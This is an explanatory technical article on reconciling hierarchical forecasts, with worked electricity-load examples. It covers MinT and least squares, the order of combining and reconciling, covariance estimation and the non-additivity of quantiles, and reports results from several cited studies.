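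Hyndman and colleagues justified least squares by showing that it is optimal, whatever the covariances, if the base forecasts' errors add up in the same way as the data. But since the outcomes always add up, the errors can add up only if the forecasts already do, and then there is nothing to reconcile. They present the condition as an approximation, but it ignores the gaps between the forecasts and their sums, which reconciliation has to spread across the forecasts.

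Least squares reconciliation is guaranteed never to increase the sum of squared errors over all nodes, a result Nguyen and colleagues credit to Panagiotelis and colleagues. If the actual total is 98 megawatts, with 42 in one region and 56 in the other, reconciliation reduces the sum of squared errors from 44 to 10.7. Forecasts for individual nodes can still get worse. If the actual total is 90, with regional values of 40 and 50, the original regional forecasts were exactly right and reconciliation makes each of them wrong by 3.3 megawatts.

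In a large hierarchy, this can make forecasts of small series much less accurate. When Di Fonzo and Girolimetto reconciled 525 series of Australian tourism data, least squares raised the mean squared error of the 304 component series by about 14 percent on average. Every time, it also produced negative forecasts of visitor nights for between 15 and 119 series.

**MinT** (minimum trace), which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced in 2019, uses the full error covariance. It minimises the sum of the coherent forecasts' error variances, which is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of their error covariance matrix.

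Correlation between the regional errors changes how reliable the bottom-up sum is. If the correlation in the example is 0.5, the sum has an error variance of 12, and the direct forecast gets a weight of 3/4. If it is −0.5, the sum is as reliable as the direct forecast, and the reconciled total is 95.

If the covariance is known, MinT requires no trade-off between accuracy at different levels. Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, cite a proof that the same $G$ is optimal however the forecaster weights errors at different nodes. An operator who cares only about the total and one who cares only about South should therefore reconcile in the same way. This no longer holds when the covariance has to be estimated.

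### Reconciliation as combination

In the example, every reconciled forecast was a weighted average of a direct and an indirect forecast. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping built a method on this idea in *Understanding forecast reconciliation* (2021). For each level of the hierarchy, they keep that level's base forecasts fixed and adjust the component forecasts to match. They then average the results for all the levels, along with the bottom-up forecasts.

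In the two-region network, keeping the total at 100 gives 45 for North and 55 for South, while bottom-up gives 40 and 50. Averaging the two methods gives 42.5 and 52.5, for a total of 95. This average weights the bottom-up sum and the direct forecast equally, even though the bottom-up sum has twice the error variance. The total therefore has an error variance of 3.0 instead of the lowest possible 2.67.

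In August 2026, Li and colleagues proved that MinT itself is a set of optimal forecast combinations, one for each component. Suppose North has substations N1 and N2, and South has S1 and S2. There are four ways to forecast N1:

- N1's own base forecast;
- the forecast for North, minus N2;
- the forecast for the total, minus N2, S1 and S2;
- the forecast for the total, minus South and N2.

In general, a component has one such candidate for each aggregate in the hierarchy, plus its own forecast. Li and colleagues show that every linear reconciliation in which $GS$ is the identity matrix amounts to averaging each component's candidates, with weights that add up to one, and then summing the components. MinT corresponds to the weights that Bates and Granger's formula gives for each component's candidates. Hollyman and colleagues' method leaves out candidates that, like the last one, subtract the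 forecast for a different branch.

MinT is therefore a form of node-first combination. In the earlier network with offsetting errors, node-first weights gave a poor total. MinT avoids this because one of its candidate forecasts for North is the total minus South, and that candidate's errors depend on the errors in both the total and South forecasts. With the right covariances, combining at each component and then summing gives the same total as combining the direct forecast with the bottom-up sum.

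Li and colleagues tested several versions on two Australian datasets. One has 23 series of daily electricity generation by energy source, with forecasts up to a week ahead. The other has 63 monthly unemployment series, divided by state and by how long people had been looking for work, with forecasts up to a year ahead. A separate time series model produced the base forecasts for each series. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over horizons and, where marked, over all series.

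| Method | Electricity, total | Electricity, all series | Unemployment, total | Unemployment, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts, not coherent | 18.24 | 11.58 | 115.57 | 24.84 |
| Bottom-up | 23.50 | 12.12 | 197.33 | 31.56 |
| Hollyman and colleagues' method | 20.48 | 11.66 | 177.10 | 28.57 |
| Ordinary least squares | 18.20 | 11.39 | 127.69 | 22.95 |
| MinT, covariance straight from past errors | 18.33 | 11.16 | 139.84 | 24.14 |
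| MinT, correlations shrunk towards zero | 18.18 | 11.09 | 148.79 | 24.74 |
| MinT, covariance shrunk towards a one-factor model | 18.18 | 11.08 | 130.71 | 22.60 |
| One-factor version with weights pulled towards equality | 18.10 | 11.06 | 128.02 | 22.34 |

The one-factor model assumes that the errors at all nodes share a single influence. The last row shows the more accurate of two penalties on each dataset, with each component's weights estimated separately.

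For electricity, reconciliation reduced the average error by about 4 percent but left the error for the total almost unchanged. For unemployment, no reconciled forecast of the total was as good as the direct one. MinT with correlations shrunk towards zero increased the error for the total by 29 percent, even though it reduced the error for the most detailed series by 10 percent. So estimated covariances do lead to a trade-off between levels, and someone who only needed the national figure would have done better to use the direct forecast.

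### Is it the constraint or the extra information?

Nguyen and colleagues argued in May 2026 that much of the gain from reconciliation may come from pooling information, because each base forecast typically uses only its own series' history. A reconciled forecast for North also draws on the histories of South and the total. Researchers usually credit the gain to making the forecasts add up.

MinT's theory assumes that this kind of pooling adds no useful information. It requires each base forecast to be unbiased given the history of every series, so North's forecast must already include any useful information in South's history. When this condition holds, all the gain comes from the constraint, but separate single-series models hardly ever meet it.

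Nguyen and colleagues propose information combination to use the information more fully. It regresses the outcome at each node on the past base forecasts for all the nodes. The resulting forecasts add up automatically because the outcomes do and every regression has the same inputs. If the regressions predict North as 0.6 times its own base forecast plus 0.1 times the total's, and South as 0.7 times its own plus 0.1 times the total's, the regression for the total will have coefficients of 0.6 on North's forecast, 0.7 on South's and 0.2 on the total's.

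A regression can improve forecasts that are already coherent. If the forecasts are 90 for the total and 40 and 50 for its two parts, they already add up, so MinT changes nothing. But if North's load has usually been higher than forecast when South's forecast was high, a regression can use that pattern to adjust North's forecast.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with their two-component network driven by a hidden factor. In one case, each forecast used only its own series' history. In the other, the forecaster of one component knew the factor's next value, much as a finance ministry knows its own payment schedule when it forecasts government spending. The table gives the sum of the mean squared errors at the three nodes.

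| Method | Each forecast uses its own history | One forecaster has inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Ordinary least squares | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

In the first case, reconciliation barely helped, and information combination reduced the error by 1.3 percent. In the second, MinT captured most of the inside knowledge, because a gap between the informed forecast and the others showed which way the others were wrong. Information combination could use the informed forecast itself as well as the gap, so its error reached the theoretical minimum of 4, apart from simulation noise.

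Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's work on Hollyman and colleagues' method also suggests that the extra information matters. On the 525 tourism series, the original method reduced the mean squared error by 2.9 percent on average, compared with 2.4 percent for MinT, but it used two sets of component forecasts, one from exponential smoothing and one from seasonal averages. A version that used only exponential smoothing, and also ruled out negative forecasts, reduced the error by 2.0 percent, so the original method's advantage over MinT seems to have come from the second set of forecasts.

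The drawback of information combination is that it has many more coefficients to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 112 Australian tourism series, starting with 120 months of data. When the base forecasts came from ARIMA models (a standard family of time series models), plain regressions had an average squared error more than four times that of the base forecasts. With penalties that kept the coefficients small, the error was between 1 and 10 percent lower than that of the base forecasts, depending on the version. MinT increased the average error by 6 percent, mostly because it made the forecasts of the national total worse, although it improved the regional forecasts by 6 percent.

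### Estimating the error covariance

$W$ is hard to estimate. For the 63 unemployment series, it has 2,016 distinct entries, with only about 130 months of past errors per model to estimate them from. Forecasters usually estimate $W$ from errors one step ahead and assume the same pattern holds at longer horizons. If one model adapts quickly and another captures the long-run trend, their relative accuracy could easily change with the horizon.

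A wrong estimate of error variance can cancel out the benefit of reconciliation. In the 100/40/50 example, suppose the operator thinks the direct forecast has an error variance of 16 when it is really 4. The direct forecast then gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 2/3, and the reconciled total has an error variance of 4.0, the same as the direct forecast had before reconciliation.

Shrinkage reduces this risk by pulling the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern. Aikawa and colleagues instead resample the past errors 5,000 times to see how much the entries of the inverse covariance matrix vary. Then they choose the $G$ that gives the smallest error under the least favourable matrix in that range. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the base forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

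| Data | Total, MinT | Total, worst-case method | Components, MinT | Components, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Australian tourism | 0.698 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.844 |
| Walmart sales | 0.967 | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.751 |
| Swiss electricity | 1.050 | 0.946 | 1.021 | 1.013 |

The worst-case method was better for the total on all four datasets, but much worse for the tourism components. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that the estimated covariance was already close to the truth for the tourism data, so the extra caution made the forecasts less accurate. That doesn't explain why the tourism total improved so much. Their method also drops the requirement that $GS$ be the identity matrix, so it can correct biased base forecasts, which may explain some of its advantage over MinT. Each dataset had only one test period, and the Swiss one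 lasted 19 days.

### Biased forecasts and outliers

Reconciliation can't detect a bias that leaves the parts summing to the total. If a wrong weather forecast makes every load forecast 5 percent too low, the parts still sum to the total and reconciliation leaves the forecasts unchanged. A bias at a single node does create a gap between the total and the sum of its parts, but reconciliation then spreads part of the bias to other nodes. It therefore makes sense to correct any bias visible in past errors before reconciling.

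One bad forecast can affect the whole hierarchy. Suppose the forecasts are 25 megawatts for each of four substations, 50 for South and 100 for the total, but someone enters 80 for North instead of 50. Least-squares reconciliation raises the forecasts for North's substations to 32.1 each, lowers those for South's to 22.1 each and raises the total to 108.6.

Wang and colleagues replace the squared changes with measures that are less sensitive to large changes. In this example, minimising the sum of absolute changes alters only North, which returns to 50. They also use Huber's loss, which squares small changes but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. In their simulations, minimising absolute changes under the equal-variance assumption did well at medium and long horizons, sometimes better than any other method they tried.

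This protection depends on enough cross-checks. In the two-region example, any way of sharing the 10-megawatt gap among the three forecasts gives the same sum of absolute changes, so the method can't identify which forecast is wrong. An unusual forecast can also be correct. If North's forecaster entered 80 because a large factory was about to open, a robust method would discard the most useful forecast in the network. The operator should find out why a forecast stands out before letting the method override it.

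### Large hierarchies and adjustments that are hard to explain

Reconciliation also takes more computation as hierarchies grow. Even ordinary least squares solves a system of equations with one unknown per component. Hyndman and colleagues suggest storing only the non-zero entries of $S$, or using an iterative method that closely approximates the exact answer. Aikawa and colleagues' worst-case method took tens of seconds on hierarchies of up to 35 series, and they say it isn't practical for very large ones.

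Li and colleagues' result makes it possible to split one large problem into many small ones. The unemployment data have 48 components with 16 candidate forecasts each, so 48 separate problems with 16 weights each can replace a single problem with 768 weights. Both approaches give exactly the same answer if the weights are not penalized. When they are, the separate problems usually gave slightly more accurate forecasts, perhaps because they ignore many poorly estimated covariances.

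Users may still find the adjustments hard to accept. Li and colleagues give the example of a store's forecast for bottled water, which can change because of forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions. A store manager might reasonably ask why. If the result is written as a weighted average of candidates, the forecaster can answer by showing, for instance, how much weight went to the store's own forecast and how much to the regional forecast minus the other stores' forecasts. But with 16 candidates per component, as in the unemployment data, even that explanation is long, and some of the weights may be negative.

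## Combining before or after reconciliation

An operator with several forecasters can combine their forecasts at each node and then reconcile the result (combine-then-reconcile), or reconcile each forecaster's set of forecasts and then combine the reconciled sets (reconcile-then-combine).

### When the two orders agree

The table shows ordinary least squares and plain averages applied to the two-region network, where A forecasts 100, 60 and 44 megawatts and B forecasts 110, 68 and 40.

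| Load in megawatts | Total | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reconciled | 101.33 | 58.67 | 42.67 |
| B, reconciled | 109.33 | 68.67 | 40.67 |
| Average of the two reconciled sets | 105.33 | 63.67 | 41.67 |
| Average of the base forecasts | 105.00 | 64.00 | 42.00 |
| That average, reconciled | 105.33 | 63.67 | 41.67 |

The two orders agree because this kind of reconciliation multiplies the forecasts by a fixed matrix, $M = SG$. If $\hat{y}^j$ holds forecaster $j$'s forecasts for all the nodes and $v_j$ is that forecaster's weight, then

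$$
M\sum_j v_j\,\hat{y}^j \;=\; \sum_j v_j\,M\hat{y}^j .
$$

This holds for any matrix and any weights, as long as every forecaster gets the same matrix and every node gets the same weights.

### When they differ

Most reconciliation methods estimate $M$ from past errors, so each forecaster gets a different $M$. Suppose A's error variance is 1 for the total and 4 for each region, B's is 4 for the total and 1 for each region, and all the errors are independent.

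Reconciling A's forecasts with A's own variances barely changes A's total, which becomes 100.4. B's total moves further, to 108.7, because B's regional forecasts are more reliable than its total. The average of the two reconciled totals is 104.6. If the operator averages first, the averaged forecasts have an error variance of 1.25 at every node, so reconciliation weights them equally and gives 105.3. The error variance of the total is 0.56 if the operator reconciles first and 0.83 if they average first. Averaging first gives a higher variance because it mixes A's good total with B's poor one, and reconciliation can't separate them afterwards.

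Better weights would fix this. If the operator gives A a weight of 0.8 for the total and 0.2 in each region, then combines and reconciles, the error variance falls to 0.53 at every node. No unbiased linear method can achieve a lower variance with these six forecasts.

If the operator reconciles the component forecasts first and then combines them with weights that vary by node, the combined forecasts generally don't add up, so the operator would have to reconcile them again.

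Missing forecasts are another reason to combine first. A forecaster who covers only South has nothing to reconcile, but the operator can still include their forecast in South's average. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo therefore treat reconcile-then-combine as an option only when every forecaster covers every node.

### Doing both in one step

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo avoid choosing an order by solving a single problem. They stack all the base forecasts into one long column $\hat{y}$, which has six entries for A and B. A matrix $K$ of zeros and ones records which node each forecast refers to, and $W$ is the error covariance matrix of all six. A third matrix $C$ holds the adding-up rules. In the two-region network it is the row $(1, -1, -1)$, so $Cy = 0$ means that the total minus North minus South is zero. The coherent combination is the $y$ that solves

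$$
\min_y\;(\hat{y}-Ky)'\,W^{-1}(\hat{y}-Ky)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad Cy=0 .
$$

The method finds three loads that add up and are as close as possible to all six forecasts. It gives less weight to forecasts that are usually unreliable, and less to forecasts that tend to share the same error than to independent ones. If a forecaster skips a node, $K$ has one fewer row.

The solution is

$$
\hat{y}^c = W_c K'W^{-1}\hat{y},
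\qquad
\tilde{y}^c = \hat{y}^c - W_cC'(CW_cC')^{-1}C\hat{y}^c,
\qquad
W_c=(K'W^{-1}K)^{-1}.
$$

Here $\hat{y}^c$ is the best combination without the adding-up rules, $W_c$ is its error covariance, and the middle formula adjusts $\hat{y}^c$ to make it coherent. The method reduces to MinT when there is only one forecaster, and to Bates and Granger's weights when there is a single node and no adding-up rules. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that if the base forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is known, no other linear, unbiased and coherent method has a smaller error variance at any node.

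The formula first makes a global combination, in which North's entry in $\hat{y}^c$ can draw on all six forecasts, not just the two for North. It then adjusts the result using the error covariance of that combination. Although this resembles combine-then-reconcile, combining each node separately and then applying a standard reconciliation generally gives a different answer, because it ignores part of the information in $W$.

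Li and colleagues explain MinT using candidate forecasts, which also help show what the single step adds. With two forecasters, A and B, one candidate for North is A's total minus B's forecast for South, which is 100 − 40 = 60. This candidate is sensible if A is good at totals and B is good at regions. An operator who reconciles each forecaster's forecasts separately and then averages the results never makes this subtraction.

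The earlier network with offsetting errors shows how much accuracy each order can lose. In that network, A's regional errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.9, while B's have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Suppose each forecaster also forecasts the total directly, with an error that has a variance of 2 and is independent of all the other errors.

| Error variance | Total | Each region |
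|---|---|---|
| Best weights at each node, then reconcile | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Reconcile each forecaster, then average | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| Single step | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Combining before reconciling again gives A a weight of only 0.2 in both regions and mostly loses A's accurate sum. Reconciling first keeps that sum, but the plain average then gives A's bad split between the regions as much weight as B's good one.

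### Errors that allow two steps

For some patterns of error, the single step gives the same result as one of the two-step procedures.

If errors are uncorrelated between nodes, global and local combination give the same result, so the single step is equivalent to combining the forecasts at each node with Bates and Granger's weights and then reconciling them. Errors were uncorrelated in the example where A was good at the total and B at the regions. This is unlikely in a real network, because one wrong weather forecast affects many nodes.

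Plain averages are optimal if errors are uncorrelated between forecasters and every forecaster has the same error covariance across nodes. Both orders and the single step then give the same forecasts. They also give the same forecasts if one forecaster's errors are larger than another's by the same factor at every node, although the weights are then unequal.

When forecasters' errors are uncorrelated with each other but have different patterns across nodes, the formula implies that reconciling each forecaster first loses nothing, provided the operator then merges the reconciled sets by global combination. In the network with offsetting errors, the global weights give A a weight of 0.64 for the sum of the two regions but only 0.12 for the difference between them. A plain average of the reconciled sets gives A 0.5 for both.

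The size of $W$ limits what the operator can estimate. Twenty forecasters and seven nodes make 140 forecasts, whose covariance matrix has 9,870 distinct entries. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend assuming that different forecasters' errors are uncorrelated and estimating one covariance matrix per forecaster, which leaves 560 entries to estimate. They also shrink each matrix's correlations towards zero. The assumption is usually false, since forecasters share data and methods, but the separate matrices keep the correlations between nodes that reconciliation relies on.

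### Simulated forecasters

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also compared these procedures in their seven-series simulations. They varied the number of forecasters (4, 10 or 20), the number of past periods used to estimate weights and covariances (50, 100 or 200) and the forecasters' behaviour (six settings). They ran each of the 54 cases 500 times, with 100 test periods per run.

The table shows one setting with 100 past periods, in which the forecasters were unbiased and their errors were correlated between nodes. The figures are mean absolute errors relative to a plain average at each node without reconciliation.

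| Procedure | 4 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 20 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then reconcile | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Reconcile each forecaster, then average | 0.915 | 0.959 | 0.978 |
| Single step, one covariance matrix per forecaster | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.972 |
| Single step, full covariance matrix | 0.939 | 1.109 | 1.286 |

Reconciling first did better than averaging first, and the recommended single step did better still. The differences shrank as the number of forecasters grew, probably because a plain average of twenty forecasts already removes most of their individual errors. Using the full covariance matrix is optimal in theory, but with twenty forecasters it raised the error by 29 percent because there were far too few observations to estimate the matrix.

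Girolimetto and Di Fonzo report that the recommended version ranked first in 51 of the 54 cases in which every forecaster predicted every series, and that reconciling before combining came second in 37. The figure of 51 seems slightly too high, because their tables show five cases in which combining first with full covariance weights had a lower error. All five had 10 or 20 forecasters who responded differently to the signals that drove the series, so there was more to gain from unequal weights.

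The design also suits the recommended version because each forecaster's own noise was independent of the others'. When the noise was also independent between nodes, the advantage disappeared. With four forecasters in that setting, the single step scored 0.955, reconciling first 0.953 and averaging first 0.959.

In a second set of 54 cases, forecasters came and went, and only 40 percent of them took part frequently. The single step ranked first in 50 of these cases. The simpler method of averaging and then reconciling ranked first in the other four and second in 47, and it lost little accuracy. With ten forecasters and 50 past periods, for example, it scored 0.945, compared with 0.941 for the single step. Variance weights followed by reconciliation scored 1.276, because reconciliation can't repair a combination whose weights are badly wrong.

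### Australian electricity generation

For their test on real data, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo used 23 daily series of Australian electricity generation, 15 of them components such as wind and solar. The three forecasters were standard time series models, each fitted separately to every series. The models were first fitted to 140 days of data, and the test covered about 220 days, with forecasts one to seven days ahead. The errors in the table are again relative to the plain average.

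| Method | Absolute error, days 1–7 | Squared error, days 1–7 | Squared error, day 1 | Squared error, day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.0331 | 1.0393 | 1.0796 | 1.0142 |
| Best single model, reconciled | 1.0235 | 1.0257 | 1.0478 | 1.0116 |
| Reconcile each model, then average | 0.9915 | 0.9859 | 0.9827 | 0.9911 |
| Average, then reconcile | 0.9930 | 0.9890 | 0.9875 | 0.9962 |
| Variance weights, then reconcile | 0.9882 | 0.9910 | 0.9586 | 1.0114 |
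| Full covariance weights, then reconcile | 1.0215 | 1.0773 | 1.0026 | 1.0981 |
| Single step | 0.9843 | 0.9808 | 0.9481 | 0.9993 |

The differences are small. If the plain average missed by 100 megawatts, averaging and then reconciling would miss by 99.3, reconciling and then averaging by 99.15, and the single step by 98.4. With plain averages, the order changed the absolute error by about 0.15 percent. The choice of weights mattered far more. Among procedures that combine first, switching from variance weights to full covariance weights raised the absolute error by more than 3 percent. Averaging the three models instead of using the best one also helped more than any reconciliation method did.

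The ranking depends on the error measure and the horizon. Combining with variance weights and then reconciling was the best two-step method on absolute errors, but both plain-average methods beat it on squared errors. The single step did best one day ahead, with a squared error 5 percent below the plain average's. From the fifth day on, both plain-average methods had lower squared errors than the single step. A likely reason is that the covariances came from one-day-ahead errors.

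Significance tests don't clearly separate the better methods. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo computed a model confidence set for each series, which contains the methods that the data can't rule out as the best. For absolute errors over all seven days, at the 95 percent level, the single step and the unreconciled plain average were each in this set for 22 of the 23 series. One day ahead, the single step was in the set for all 23 series and the plain average for 20. The best single model was in it for only 13, so the tests support combining the models more strongly than they support any particular order of combining and reconciling.

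### Ambulance demand

Researchers who both combine and reconcile forecasts have often used one order without testing the other. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo cite Spiliotis and colleagues, who in 2019 combined forecasts before reconciling them in temporal hierarchies, which divide longer periods of time into shorter ones.

In *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting in Emergency Medical Services*, Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman (2024) also combined forecasts before reconciling them. They forecast 1,530 series of daily incidents for a British ambulance service, broken down by area, priority and type of incident. They averaged the forecasts from four models (the distribution of past days, exponential smoothing and two Poisson regressions, which are designed for counts) and reconciled the average with MinT. The table gives absolute errors for forecasts 43 to 84 days ahead, scaled by those of a forecast that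 repeats the value from a week earlier.

| Forecast | National total | Health boards | Most detailed series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.599 | 0.774 | 0.993 |
| Average, reconciled | 0.560 | 0.765 | 1.557 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.979 | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| Exponential smoothing, reconciled | 0.785 | 0.845 | 0.994 |

Reconciling the average improved the national forecast by 7 percent but made the forecasts for the 691 most detailed series 57 percent worse. Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman suggest that these series are too noisy for reconciliation to help.

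They also reconciled each model on its own. At the most detailed level, this barely raised the errors of exponential smoothing but raised those of the other three models by 76 to 103 percent. A forecaster who reconciles first would see this and could drop those three models before averaging. But that would reduce accuracy at higher levels, where the reconciled average was much better than reconciled exponential smoothing.

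### Averaging over different hierarchies

Combining sometimes has to come after reconciliation. In *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024) used one forecasting method with twelve hierarchies. The hierarchies had the same total and components, but their middle levels grouped similar series in different ways. They reconciled the forecasts within each hierarchy using MinT, then averaged the reconciled forecasts for the total and the components across hierarchies. Averaging before reconciling would have changed nothing, because the base forecasts for the total and the components were the same in every hierarchy.

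The table gives the average scaled error of the total and the components for 304 Australian tourism series and 98 causes of death in the United States.

| Hierarchy | Tourism | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base forecasts) | 0.6945 | 0.7530 |
| Total and components only | 0.6944 | 0.7528 |
| Natural groups, such as regions or types of disease | 0.6913 | 0.7501 |
| Best single clustering | 0.6909 | 0.7496 |
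| Average over twelve clusterings | 0.6902 | 0.7423 |
| One hierarchy containing all the clusters | 0.7068 | 0.8091 |

Averaging gave the lowest error on both datasets. It improved on the best single clustering by only 0.1 percent for tourism and by 1 percent for mortality, where it was also significantly better than every other method in the comparison.

The last row is the most relevant to the order of operations. Putting all the clusters into one hierarchy and reconciling once uses the same groupings as the twelve separate reconciliations, but it gave worse forecasts than not reconciling. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger covariance matrix was too hard to estimate. Averaging the results of smaller reconciliations avoids that matrix and may also smooth out some of their estimation errors.

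The benefit of clustering seems to come mainly from having extra forecasts of sums, whichever series they contain. Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the mortality series among the clusters 100 times, keeping the shape of each hierarchy. The average over the real clusterings was significantly better than only one of the 100 shuffled versions.

Wang and colleagues also average after reconciling, but they vary the reconciliation method instead of the hierarchy. They average forecasts reconciled by minimising squared changes with forecasts reconciled by minimising absolute changes. Since the second method did better only at medium and long horizons, they tried weights that vary with the horizon. The combined forecasts still add up because every node gets the same weights at any given horizon.

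## Probability forecasts: summing before or after taking quantiles

An operator deciding how much spare generation to keep ready might plan for the network's 95 percent quantile, a load that demand has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Adding up the regions' quantiles usually gives a different answer from taking the quantile of the total load, even with one forecaster.

### Why means add and quantiles usually don't

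The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If North's expected load is 60 megawatts and South's is 40, the expected total is 100, whether the two loads tend to rise together or offset each other. But a quantile of the total also depends on how often both loads are high at the same time.

Suppose both regional forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and the two loads are independent. Each region's 95 percent quantile is 16.45 megawatts above its mean, so the sum of the two quantiles is 32.9 megawatts above the mean of the total. But the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} \approx 14.1$ megawatts, so its 95 percent quantile is only 23.3 megawatts above its mean. The sum of the regional quantiles is the total's 99 percent quantile. It corresponds to an evening when both loads are unusually high, and the chance that both exceed their 95 percent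 quantiles is only 0.25 percent.

For normal distributions in general, the summed quantiles exceed the total's own quantile by

$$
z_\alpha\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i - \sigma_{\text{Total}}\Big),
$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 at the 95 percent level, and $\sigma_{\text{Total}}$ is the total's standard deviation, which depends on the correlations between nodes as in the earlier formula for summed errors. The gap is zero at the median and negative below it, so adding up the ends of the regions' 90 percent intervals gives an interval for the total that is too wide at both ends. In the example it is 65.8 megawatts wide instead of 46.5, and it would contain the actual total 98 percent of the time.

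The problem grows with the number of nodes. The table shows how far the total's 95 percent quantile lies above its mean when every node has a standard deviation of 10.

| Correlation between nodes | 2 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 164 |
| 0.1 | 24.4 | 543 |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 1,169 |
| 1 (same as adding the quantiles) | 32.9 | 1,645 |

With 100 nodes and a correlation of 0.1, adding the quantiles gives a margin about three times too large, while assuming independence gives less than a third of the correct margin. An operator with many nodes therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the correlation, even when it is weak.

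The mean of an aggregate can be calculated from the means of its components only when the aggregate is a sum. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, give the example of an unemployment rate, which is a ratio. If 10 people out of a labour force of 100 are unemployed in one scenario and 40 out of 200 in another, and the two are equally likely, the mean rate is 15 percent, but the mean number of unemployed divided by the mean labour force is 25/150, or 16.7 percent.

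### When the orders agree, and when the sum is too low

The two orders agree when the components move together perfectly. If temperature alone determined the load in both regions, and colder weather always meant more load in each, an evening that reached North's 95 percent quantile would also reach South's, and the two quantiles would add up to the 95 percent quantile of the total. The distributions don't have to be normal or have the same shape, as long as a single driver moves every component in the same direction.

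Hu and Kang point out that, for continuous distributions, quantiles add up at every probability level only when the components move together perfectly. A forecaster who requires published quantiles to add up at every level is therefore either assuming perfect co-movement or publishing at least one wrong quantile.

It is tempting to treat the sum of quantiles as a safe upper limit, but with rare events it can be too low. Suppose two power stations each have a 4 percent chance of an outage tomorrow, independently. The 95 percent quantile of the number of outages is zero at each station, so the quantiles add up to zero. But the chance of at least one outage is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.8$ percent, so the 95 percent quantile of the total is one. With 100 such stations, the summed quantiles would still be zero, while the total's own quantile would be seven. (Adding the median sales of 1,000 slow-selling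 products goes wrong in the same way, since a median is the 50 percent quantile.)

The total's quantile can be even higher than it is when demands move together perfectly. In another of Hu and Kang's examples, two stores have skewed demand that averages 40 and 60 units. Their 95 percent quantiles add up to 154.9, which is also the total's quantile under perfect co-movement. The total's quantile is 140.7 if the demands are independent, and it could be anywhere from 114.0 to 166.4 depending on how they are related. Perfect co-movement pairs the stores' most extreme days with each other, which makes a few totals very large but leaves others in the top 5 percent close to 154.9. If one store's most extreme days fell on the milder of the other's busy days, every total in the top 5 percent could be at least 166.4.

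### Reconciling quantiles

Reconciliation adds and subtracts forecasts, so it has the same problem. The operator can reconcile the full distributions and then take quantiles, or take each node's quantile and reconcile those numbers as if they were ordinary forecasts.

In September 2026 Hu and Kang proved exactly which linear maps give the same result whether they are applied before or after taking quantiles. Suppose a map turns the forecasts $y$ into $My + d$. For any quantile other than the median, the two orders agree for every set of independent normal forecasts only if each row of $M$ is all zeros or has a single non-zero entry, which must be positive. Such a map can copy a node, rescale it or replace it with a constant, but it can't add two nodes together.

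The proof compares the two orders for one row with entries $m_j$. Taking quantiles first gives a margin of $z_\alpha\sum_j m_j\sigma_j$, and taking them afterwards gives $z_\alpha\sqrt{\sum_j m_j^2\sigma_j^2}$. The difference between their squares is proportional to $\sum_{j<k} m_j m_k \sigma_j\sigma_k$. The two margins are equal for all standard deviations only if this sum is always zero, so at most one entry can be non-zero. That entry can't be negative, because subtracting a quantity turns its 95 percent quantile into a 5 percent one.

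No reconciliation method that leaves coherent forecasts unchanged can satisfy this condition in a hierarchy with two or more components, because its row for the total would have to depend on a single node. Ordinary least squares and MinT, among others, therefore fail it. The earlier example shows the size of the effect. It uses least squares to reconcile forecasts of 100 for the total, 40 for North and 50 for South, with uncorrelated errors that each have a variance of 4.

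| 95 percent quantile, megawatts | Total | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take quantiles, then reconcile them | 101.1 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| Reconcile the distributions, then take quantiles | 99.4 | 46.0 | 56.0 |

Reconciling the quantiles makes them add up, apart from rounding, but leaves the total too high and the regions too low. The correct regional quantiles should not sum to the correct quantile of the total.

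Hu and Kang measured the gap on 85 quarterly series of overnight trips in Australia: a national total, eight states and 76 regions. They forecast each of the 28 quarters from 2011 to 2017 one quarter ahead, using exponential smoothing and normal distributions, and calculated the 95 percent quantiles for each one in both orders. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the width of the reconciled 90 percent interval.

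| Method | National | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 159.9 | 64.3 | 0 |
| MinT | 115.3 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

For bottom-up, the national gap was between 3.18 and 3.28 million trips at every date. By the normal formula, a gap of 159.9 percent means the regional standard deviations add up to about 4.2 times the national one. The summed quantiles therefore lie almost seven standard deviations above the national mean, a level that national trips would have almost no chance of exceeding under a normal model. These figures compare two calculations from the same model, so they don't show how often actual trips exceeded either one. They also come from a single hierarchy, and the gap could be much smaller where the component series are more strongly correlated.

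### Deciding what has to add up

Some users need a table that adds up, for example when regional budgets have to match a national one. Reporting means is the simplest solution, but a mean can be a poor guide to a decision. Hu and Kang tested this on the tourism regions, assuming that a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus. Planning for each region's 80 percent quantile gave an average scaled cost of 1.67, compared with 2.61 for planning for the mean. Its cost was lower at all 28 dates, although the mean had the lower squared error at 19 of them.

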